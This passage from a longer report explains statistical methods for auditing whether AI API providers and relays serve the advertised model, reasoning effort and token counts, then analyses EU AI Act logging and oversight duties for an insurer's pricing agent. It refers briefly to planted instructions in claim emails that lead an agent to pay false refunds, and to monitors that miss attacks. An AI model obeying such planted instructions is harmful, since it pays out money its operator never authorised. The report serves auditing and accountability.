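A model's answers to the same question vary, but each model has its own pattern of variation. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, use this to check whether an API serves the model it advertises. The tester sends the same prompts, with the same settings, to the API and to a trusted source, such as a copy of an open-weight model on the tester's own hardware. A statistic called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) then measures how far the two sets of answers differ:

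MMD = average match between two trusted answers + average match between two API answers − 2 × average match between a trusted answer and an API answer

In its simplest form, the match is the number of positions at which two answers to the same prompt contain the same token. Suppose two trusted answers match at 12 of 50 positions on average, and so do two API answers. If a trusted answer and an API answer also match at 12 on average, the MMD is 12 + 12 − 24 = 0. If they match at only 9, the MMD is 12 + 12 − 18 = 6.

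To check whether a value of 6 could be due to chance, the tester can pool the two sets, split them at random and recalculate the value, perhaps 1,000 times. If fewer than 5% of the random splits give a value of 6 or more, the tester rejects the claim that both sets came from the same model. An API that is running the claimed model will therefore still fail about one test in 20.

In simulations with 25 prompts and about 10 answers to each, or 250 requests, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% for models that Gao and colleagues had altered. They had either watermarked the models' text or quantised the models, which means storing their parameters at lower precision to save computing. The test detected every swap between unrelated models, but only about three quarters of swaps between closely related models, such as two sizes of Llama 3.1.

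The team also tested 31 live endpoints at nine companies that served Meta's Llama models in summer 2024. Eleven gave answers that differed detectably from those of Meta's published weights, and each audit cost less than $1. A difference doesn't prove that a company swapped the model, because quantisation or a badly implemented setting can also cause one. But some differences were as large as those between two unrelated models.

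The insurer can't run a trusted copy of Claude or GPT-6. If it buys through a relay, it can compare the relay's answers with those from the developer's own API. If it buys directly, it can save a sample of answers on the day of its acceptance test, then repeat the prompts every month and compare the results. This could reveal a change since that day, but not whether the provider was serving the advertised model at the start.

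*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a very cheap way to check whether a service is running the model it advertises, for current models. The tester repeatedly asks the model to choose from a short list of options, such as numbers or colours, and compares how often it picks each one with a reference sample. An audit asks five of these questions 50 times each, and the 250 requests cost between $0.003 and $0.048. The reference sample takes another 5,000 requests, but the tester can reuse it. In controlled trials, the test reached the right verdict more than 99.5% of the time for four advertised models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol.

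Harmless changes can also set off this test. When the researchers kept Claude Sonnet 5.5 but made minor changes, such as adding a neutral system prompt, the test wrongly rejected it in up to 31% of audits. Some minor changes also caused frequent rejections for the other three models. An alarm might therefore mean only that a provider had reworded its hidden system message. False alarms would probably be more common with subscription apps and hosted agents, where the provider controls more of the model's input. *AgentProv* (2026) applies a similar comparison to an agent's choice of tools, which is closer to what the insurer needs to know.

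*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reports that log-probabilities give a stronger signal of which model is running than text does. But the tester needs its own copy of the model to compare against, and OpenAI no longer returns log-probabilities for its newest models. A rank-based test described in *DiFR* (2025) also needs a local copy of the model, so it can't check a closed model either.

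### A relay that diverts 10% of requests

Zhang, Zhang and Qin check whether a relay is diverting requests to a weaker model by asking for random numbers or strings and counting "tells", answers that are unusual for the advertised model. Suppose a relay diverts 10% of the insurer's requests, and the weaker model gives a tell half the time while the advertised model almost never does. Each request then has a 0.10 × 0.5 = 5% chance of producing a tell. The chance of at least one tell in *m* requests is 1 − 0.95^*m*, or 40% after 10 requests and 95% after 60.

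This test is fair only if the advertised model gives a tell less than about once in 1,200 answers. Otherwise, 60 requests would wrongly incriminate an honest relay more than 5% of the time. If the advertised model gives the tell 10% of the time, diversion raises the rate only to 14%, and the tester needs far more requests to detect the increase reliably. The table shows roughly how many requests keep the rates of missed diversions and false accusations to 5% each.

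| Share of requests diverted | Advertised model almost never gives the tell | Advertised model gives it in 10% of answers |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 30 | 200 |
| 10% | 60 | 710 |
| 5% | 120 | 2,640 |

When the relay halves the share it diverts, the number of requests doubles in the middle column and roughly quadruples in the last.

Zhang, Zhang and Qin tested their method on real commercial models. When a service diverted 10% of requests to another model, about 32 requests were typically enough to rank it as more suspicious than an honest service 95% of the time. Their full test, which limits false alarms, used 80 requests. When 30% of requests were diverted, it detected the diversion 85% of the time on average, and it raised false alarms in 1.7% of honest cases. These figures cover 218 of 272 pairs of models. In the other 54 pairs, the two models were too hard to tell apart, often because they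 were closely related.

A quantised copy of the right model is even harder to detect. Cai and colleagues found that the MMD test did no better than chance when such a copy supplied 20% of the answers. They also warn that a provider can recognise test prompts and use the genuine model only for those. A request for random digits would stand out among phone claims. The insurer could instead use old claims as prompts, which Gao and colleagues' method allows.

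### Estimating hidden reasoning tokens

A provider can run the right model and still bill the wrong amount. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a benchmark run on OpenAI's o3 that cost $66,772, more than 60% of it for hidden reasoning. A 30% error in the count of hidden tokens could change the bill by more than $12,000.

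PALACE uses a small language model that reads a prompt and its final answer and predicts how many reasoning tokens came in between. A separate program first sorts the prompt by subject, such as maths or medicine, and selects a version of the model trained for that subject. If the provider's count differs too much from the prediction, PALACE marks the request as suspicious.

Wang and colleagues count a prediction as correct if it is within 33% of the true number. In one result they highlight, PALACE was correct 63.81% of the time, while simpler methods stayed below 50%. The other 36% of PALACE's estimates were off by more than 33%. If the refund run used 2,500 reasoning tokens and the provider billed for 3,000, PALACE couldn't reliably detect the overcharge. Adding up many requests helps if the errors cancel out, but a consistent error could look like overbilling or hide it.

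The training data are a bigger obstacle. Wang and colleagues trained PALACE on output from DeepSeek-R1 and a smaller model derived from it, whose reasoning researchers can read in full. To audit a closed model, PALACE needs examples of that model's reasoning, which they expect the provider to release. An estimator trained on other models might overestimate how much GPT-6 Astra reasons, because Astra writes short traces, and would then miss some overbilling.

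### Testing whether the paid effort was used

A relay can also keep the right model but lower its reasoning effort. *Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?* (Zhang, Zhang and Liu, November 2026) describes a test for this, called SWAP. It sends the relay the same puzzle twice, once at the effort the customer pays for and once at a lower effort, in random order. The puzzles are hard enough that the lower effort often fails. If the relay treats both requests alike, each answer is equally likely to be the better one.

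SWAP keeps an evidence score that starts at 1, rises when the paid effort wins and falls when it loses. SWAP certifies the service if the score reaches 20. Seven straight wins bring the score to about 32. A relay that treats both requests alike has at most a 5% chance of reaching 20, however long the test runs.

The researchers tried 27 models and could audit 20 of them. On a relay they built themselves, SWAP certified every honest service and wrongly certified 3.7% of the downgraded ones. They then ran 89 audits on seven commercial relays. Sixty-nine passed, nine looked like downgrades, and 11 looked like upgrades, in which the relay ran low-effort requests at a higher effort. Six of the seven relays failed at least one audit. The results for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite show the difference clearly:

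| Relay | Score at paid effort | Score at low effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.94 | 0.06 | Certified |
| B | 1.00 | 0.11 | Certified |
| C | 0.07 | 0.05 | Downgrade |
| G | 1.00 | 0.93 | Upgrade |

Customers who pay by the token pay for the extra reasoning when a relay upgrades a request to a higher effort level. A low-effort request cost about five times as much on one relay as on another that ran it correctly.

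Some of the failures are less convincing. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 0.90 and 0.72 on one relay and 0.90 and 0.70 on another, both close to the 0.95 and 0.67 the researchers measured on an unmodified connection, but SWAP labelled the first relay an upgrade and the second a downgrade. The 5% guarantee covers only false certification, so an honest relay can still fail if the test reaches its request limit too soon.

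SWAP also can't audit some of the strongest models. An audit of Claude Fable 5.2 would cost more than $10, and GPT-6 Astra and Claude Sonnet 5.5 did about as well on the puzzles at low effort as at higher effort. Zhang, Zhang and Liu infer from the similar scores that a downgrade would do customers little harm on tasks like these, but it might do more harm when the task is judging a suspicious email.

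In their repeated tests on an unmodified connection, the gap between Gemini 3 Flash's scores at high and low effort varied from 0.07 to 0.26 over four dates in October and November. The insurer's monthly comparison can therefore make an honest relay look dishonest if the reference sample is old. SWAP avoids this by sending both requests at nearly the same time.

### Answers that someone has made longer

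A provider could also serve the right model, count every token correctly and still inflate the bill by secretly telling the model to write more. *The More It Says, the More You Pay* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) simulated five ways of doing this on four open-weight models. Each made the average answer more than ten times as long, mostly with little loss of accuracy.

One audit sends each of 20 questions twice, once unchanged and once with an instruction to answer at greater length. The instruction normally adds a lot of text, but it adds much less if the provider has already lengthened the answer. Across tests in which the provider lengthened anywhere from none to all of the answers, the average detection rate was 85.1% and the average false-alarm rate stayed below 2%.

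The audit flagged seven of 15 live third-party services, though Chen and colleagues stress that this doesn't prove any provider acted deliberately. It flagged four of the five services that advertised GPT-5.4 mini but none of the four that advertised GPT-4o mini. This difference is another reason for caution, because the newer model may simply respond differently to a request for more text, and the researchers had set their threshold using other models. The audit covers only visible text, so it can't check the count of hidden reasoning tokens.

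### One bad refund

All these tests work best on many requests, and none can explain a particular payment. Suppose the insurer establishes that its relay sent 10% of June's requests to a weaker model, and that the weaker model pays 10% of claims containing a planted instruction while the advertised model pays 2%. The chance that the weaker model made a given false payment is then 0.10 × 0.10 ÷ (0.10 × 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.02), or about 36%. The insurer would have good reason to complain to the relay, but it still wouldn't know which model read the email or why that model paid the claim.

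Nobody can take new samples from the service as it ran last June, so if the insurer starts testing only after it discovers the refund, it learns only about the current service.

### Records that need the provider's help

A signed usage record could list which model version handled a request, the effort level, and the number of reasoning tokens. The provider couldn't change the record later without detection, but the signature wouldn't prove that the record was true when it was signed.

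Special hardware could provide stronger evidence. A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a processor that can prove which software and model it is running. When Cai and colleagues ran a small Llama model in one, throughput fell by about 3% with 64 simultaneous requests and 15% with a single request. Customers would have to trust the hardware maker, and the provider would have to publish a fingerprint of the model to check against, which it could do without releasing the model itself.

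Wang and colleagues describe an earlier system, CoIn, for checking hidden tokens. The provider builds a hash tree, a set of linked digital fingerprints that commits it to a particular reasoning trace, and an auditor then asks for parts of the trace to check. This can expose a false count or meaningless padding without giving the customer the whole trace. But it misses repeated reasoning and is less sensitive to small overcharges. Wang and colleagues also object that a provider who controls the whole process can choose what data to expose.

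A trusted auditor contractually allowed to read full traces could also compare them directly with the bill. In the false refund case, the auditor could confirm the model, the reasoning effort and the token count.

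## The EU AI Act: a duty to monitor when someone else holds the logs

A provider can refuse to sign usage records or to show its reasoning traces to an auditor. The EU's AI Act leaves companies less choice, because it requires automatic logs, human oversight and monitoring for certain systems. But these duties fall on different companies, and some duties cover only the records that the company controls.

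### Which systems, and from when

The duties apply to high-risk systems, and the agent that refunds phone claims is probably not one. According to McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight*, the insurance entry in Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, covers risk assessment and pricing for individuals' life and health policies. The law firm William Fry explains that the European Commission's draft guidelines on classification exclude systems that a company uses only to manage claims from the high-risk category. An insurer could therefore lose thousands of euros to planted instructions without the Act's logging duties applying.

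The duties would apply if the same insurer used an agent to price health insurance. Suppose the agent recommends a monthly premium based on an applicant's form and a doctor's letter. It misclassifies a healed back injury as a chronic illness, and the insurer charges the applicant €40 a month too much.

The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but technical standards and national authorities were not ready. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses, such as health insurance pricing, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. Vaughan's argument that Codex's encrypted instructions conflict with the Act therefore cannot apply until December 2027 at the earliest. Even then, it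 would apply only where Codex formed part of a high-risk system, and Annex III does not list programming.

Systems already in use on the starting date stay exempt until their design changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. An insurer that launched its pricing agent in November 2027 could therefore avoid the duties for a while. Providers retire old models, though, so the insurer would eventually have to replace the one its agent uses. The Omnibus does not settle whether that is a significant change, but it looks like one, because the model reads the doctor's letter and recommends the premium.

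### The chain of duties

The Act assigns most of the design work for a high-risk system to its provider and most of the work during use to the deployer. Nearly every duty has a qualification.

| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires | Qualification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | A system that can record events automatically | Traceability appropriate to the system's purpose |
| 13 | Provider | Instructions that explain how to collect, store and interpret the logs | "Where relevant" |
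| 14 | Provider | A design that people can oversee and stop | "As appropriate and proportionate" |
| 19 | Provider | Keeping the automatic logs for at least six months | Logs under the provider's control |
| 26 | Deployer | Monitoring the system and reporting risks | Based on the provider's instructions |
| 26 | Deployer | Keeping the automatic logs for at least six months | Logs under the deployer's control |

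Under *Article 12*, one purpose of the logs is to support the monitoring that Article 26 requires of deployers. *Article 13* requires enough transparency for deployers to interpret the system's output, and *Recital 72*, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, says the transparency rules are meant to help deployers meet their own obligations. A provider that sold a pricing system with no usable logs would therefore struggle to comply, even though Article 13 requires an explanation of the logging only "where relevant".

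The European Commission's text of *Article 14* requires that the people overseeing the system be able to notice anomalies, override or reverse an output, and stop the system "in a safe state". For the pricing agent, a safe state might mean that no new premium reaches an applicant, so an interrupt button that lets a running tool call finish might not be enough. But the provider can either build in the oversight measures or specify measures for the deployer to carry out, so it could meet much of the duty by telling the insurer to have an underwriter approve every premium.

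Deployers must assign competent people to this work. If they have reason to think that using the system as instructed presents a risk, as the Act defines it, they must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend its use. If they identify a serious incident, they must report it immediately. Both duties begin only when the deployer notices a problem, so an insurer with poor records may report fewer problems than a careful competitor because it finds fewer.

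### Logs "under their control"

Article 26 limits log-keeping to logs under the deployer's control, and there are two ways to understand this limit.

The limit may simply spare deployers an impossible duty. A small insurer can't store records that exist only on OpenAI's servers, and fining it for not having them would achieve little. Article 19, in the Future of Life Institute's copy, gives providers a matching duty with the same limit, so the records need not be lost. datenschutz notizen, a German data-protection site, describes log-keeping as a shared obligation. On this reading, whichever company controls a log has to keep it.

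The limit may also reduce a customer's duty because of how a product is designed. The Compliance API did not cover Claude Cowork until August 2026, so a company that used Cowork for high-risk work before then could have argued that it controlled no central log. Customers with the weakest records would then have the lightest duty and less reason to pay for a better product.

The first reading fits the wording better and is probably what the legislators intended. How much the second reading matters depends on whether "control" means having the record or being able to get it. The Act does not define the term.

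| Why the insurer lacks a record | If control means having it | If control means being able to get it |
|---|---|---|
| It left the recording switched off | No breach | Probably a breach |
| Its plan does not include the export | No breach | Arguable |
| It let OpenAI's log files expire after 30 days | No breach | A breach |
| The provider withholds the reasoning | No breach | No breach |

The broader meaning is more sensible, because otherwise an insurer could avoid the six-month minimum by never downloading OpenAI's files. The first row is harder to settle, because Article 26 covers logs that the system has generated, and there may be none if recording is off. But deployers must also follow the instructions for use, so the insurer would have broken that rule if the instructions told it to turn recording on.

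The duty to monitor has no exception for deployers whose logs are controlled by someone else. An insurer that had no logs to keep would still have to show how it monitored the system. However, the Act ties this monitoring to the provider's instructions, so a deployer could have little to do if those instructions don't ask for much.

Some missing records are the deployer's own fault. In *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, Sharma, a consultant who has assessed about a dozen organisations, describes companies that have retention policies but cannot show that the policies cover their AI systems, or often that anyone knows how to retrieve the logs. Sharma sells this kind of advice and the sample is small, but the problem is plausible and a better product would not fix it.

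A more serious gap is that the log-keeping duties in these articles usually don't cover records on the servers of the company that made the underlying model. When a business builds a high-risk system on a purchased model, the model's maker is usually a supplier, not the system's provider or deployer.

### An insurer that is both provider and deployer

Articles 12 to 14 work best when one company designs the whole system and another uses it. If the insurer builds its health pricing agent on Claude or GPT-6 through an API, it is both the provider and the deployer, because it develops the system and puts it into service under its own name. The insurer, not Anthropic or OpenAI, must then build the logs, write the instructions and supply a stop button.

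| What the insurer does | Provider of the high-risk system | Role of the model's maker |
|---|---|---|
| Builds a pricing agent on an API | The insurer | Supplier of the model |
| Uses a general-purpose app or hosted agent for pricing | The insurer, because it changed the product's purpose | Initial provider of the product |
| Buys a finished pricing system from a software company | The software company | Supplier to the software company |

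The insurer is the deployer in every row. When it uses an API, its own program can also meet most of the provider's duties. For the model's reasoning, it depends on what the model's maker is required to supply.

Under the European Commission's text of *Article 25*, the insurer and its supplier must have a written agreement that specifies the information, technical access and other help the insurer needs "to fully comply" with the Act. The Omnibus added AI models to the list of supplies that need such an agreement, which removes any doubt that a model sold through an API counts. It also made breaches punishable by fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

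The insurer could use this rule to ask for reasoning traces. Under the Act, the help a supplier must give depends on the "generally acknowledged state of the art". The insurer could point to gpt-oss and other open-weight models, whose users can read the full reasoning. Its supplier, Anthropic, could reasonably reply that none of the four large providers advertises raw reasoning from its hosted models, so summaries are the standard. If a court accepted that, the providers' common practice would partly determine how much help they had to give their customers.

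The insurer would have a weaker position if it used a general-purpose app or a hosted agent for pricing. The initial provider must then supply documentation, information on known limitations and failure modes, and targeted access for testing, unless it has clearly stated that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system. Such a statement in the standard terms could leave the insurer with all the provider's duties and no right to this help. The insurer might still claim a written agreement under the rule for suppliers, which has no such exception, but a company that has ruled out high-risk use is unlikely to negotiate one.

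Article 25 also protects trade secrets, but the protection expressly covers only the duties of initial providers, not supplier agreements. This may slightly help an insurer that uses a model through an API, though in practice a supplier would still raise trade secrets in negotiations. The EU's AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, may publish voluntary model contract terms.

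The rule exempts makers of free and open-source tools from needing a written agreement, but the exemption excludes general-purpose models. On its face, the rule would therefore require an insurer that ran gpt-oss on its own machines to have an agreement with OpenAI, which is odd because the insurer could already record every step without OpenAI's help.

### Whether a reasoning trace is an "event"

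Article 12 requires a high-risk system to record events, but the Act does not define "event". It lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd. Those logs must include the time of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who checked the result. None of these records requires access to a model's reasoning.

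There is still a good case for logging the trace. The logs must help people identify risks, and the reasoning helped the monitors in OpenAI's tests. The model also writes the trace at a specific point in the run, as with a tool call. In the pricing case, the trace might contain the sentence in which the model mistook an old injury for a chronic illness.

There are arguments against reading the Act as requiring every trace to be readable. Companies don't normally log every intermediate step of a program, and Article 12 requires only the traceability that suits the system's purpose. A trace can also be an inaccurate record of how the model reached its answer. And if every trace had to be readable, companies could hardly use the leading closed models for high-risk work, a restriction that legislators would probably have written into the Act if they had wanted it.

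As a compromise, a provider might offer a log that records when the model reasoned and how many tokens it used, along with the encrypted reasoning. The insurer would then have stored the reasoning, but nobody there could read it. Under Article 13, deployers should be able to interpret their logs, so if the trace counts as an event, an encrypted copy seems a poor way to record it.

A court would probably not require the full text as a general rule. It might be stricter with an insurer that could not explain a particular premium, since Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of certain high-risk decisions that affect them. As with refunds, the insurer can prepare for this by having the agent quote the passage in the doctor's letter that justifies each surcharge. An underwriter who saw "back injury, fully healed in 2019" next to a surcharge for chronic illness could correct the premium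 without seeing the agent's reasoning.

No known Commission guidance or finished European standard settles the question. The Omnibus requires the Commission to issue guidelines on Articles 8 to 15, 25 and 26, which include logging and the deployer's duties. The appliedAI Institute recommends recording inputs, outputs, timestamps and users' changes, all of which an insurer that uses a model through an API can collect. The Omnibus mentions "Agentic AI" in a list of codes for organisations seeking approval to assess AI systems, but the list gives no guidance on what an agent should log.

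### What authorities can demand

An authority investigating the €40 overcharge would start with the insurer, as the provider of the pricing system. For financial institutions, that authority is normally the national financial supervisor. Article 74 lets it see the system's documentation and development data. It can also demand the source code, but only if it needs the code to check compliance and other checks have proved insufficient. Providers must also give authorities access to the automatic logs, but Article 21 again limits this to logs under the provider's control.

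The supervisor could therefore obtain the form, the letter, the tool calls and the code of the insurer's harness, but not the model's reasoning in readable form, because the insurer never had it. If missing information about the model prevents the supervisor from finishing its investigation, it can ask the AI Office for help. According to the text of Article 75 reproduced by DATUREX, a German data-protection consultancy, the AI Office must then supply, within 30 days, the information it considers relevant. The rule covers information about the model, and nobody has yet established whether that could include what the model wrote about one applicant.

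The AI Office has stronger powers over systems whose maker also developed the underlying model. If Google sold employers a finished recruitment system built on Gemini, the AI Office could order Google to explain the system, give access to it and keep any data needed for an investigation. Its officials could copy records during an inspection. Google could face daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily turnover for ignoring some orders. These powers would do little to help the health insurance applicant, because national supervisors generally still oversee systems that financial institutions provide.

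The Commission has much broader powers over the models themselves. Article 92 lets it evaluate general-purpose models to check their makers' compliance or investigate systemic risks. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out what it can request, including the model's weights, its source code and the infrastructure that runs it. Evaluators may inspect and change the system's state while they use the model, and may receive every level of access that the provider's employees have. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, these rules took effect on 10 August 2026, more than a year before the insurer's duties begin. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that they also apply to American companies, because the Act covers anyone who places a model on the EU market.

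Access to a model is different from access to the record of one customer's use. Evaluators who had access to the model and its raw reasoning could submit the applicant's form and letter 1,000 times and count how often the model misread the injury. A high count would be good evidence of a general fault, but it would not show what the model wrote when it priced this applicant's policy, or whether it was given the same instructions then.

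The regulation lets the Commission have the provider switch off logging of the evaluators' activity, so that they can experiment without the provider watching. That is sensible for an evaluation, but investigating a past decision requires a complete record that somebody kept.

The insurer may hold part of that trail in its encrypted reasoning blocks, but the regulation on evaluations contains no procedure for having the model's maker decrypt them. The insurer would do better to secure a promise of decryption in its written agreement before it starts selling policies. As a company that builds on the model, it can also complain to the AI Office if the model's maker fails to meet its own duties under the Act.

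### The United States

American oversight also focuses on the laboratories. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. An auditor might find that a laboratory's monitoring software misses certain attacks, and pre-release testers might find that a model follows planted instructions too readily. But neither arrangement gives an insurer a record of what its own AI agent did, or the insurer's regulator a way to obtain one.

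### Record-keeping rules in finance and health care

Some buyers already have record-keeping duties outside the AI Act, and for financial institutions the Act largely relies on those duties. According to the European Commission's text of Article 26, a financial institution meets the monitoring duty by following the internal governance rules in financial services law, and it keeps its AI logs with the other documents that law requires. The health insurer would probably fall under this provision, so its existing supervisor's expectations may matter more than the Act's six-month minimum.

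American securities firms face a stricter rule when another company holds their records. The Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 17a-4 requires brokers to keep business communications for at least three years. They must either store electronic records so that nobody can overwrite them or keep an audit trail of every change. An outside company that maintains the records normally has to promise the regulator access to them. A deployer might be able to excuse a missing record under the AI Act by saying that its supplier controlled it, but a broker can't do so under Rule 17a-4.

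Rules like these appear to change AI products. OpenAI's immutable log files suit firms that must prove nobody altered their records, and Anthropic's Cowork transcripts met a need of customers who do regulated work. Neither company has said that a particular rule caused the change, and large customers without such duties also want good records.

The rules that buyers must follow can also reduce what a provider keeps. Anthropic's HIPAA settings shorten the time it stores Cowork transcripts, so a hospital that discovered a mistake after two months would need its own copy. The rules for banks, brokers and hospitals have not led any of the four large closed-model providers to advertise access to raw reasoning, even though these organisations are valuable customers.
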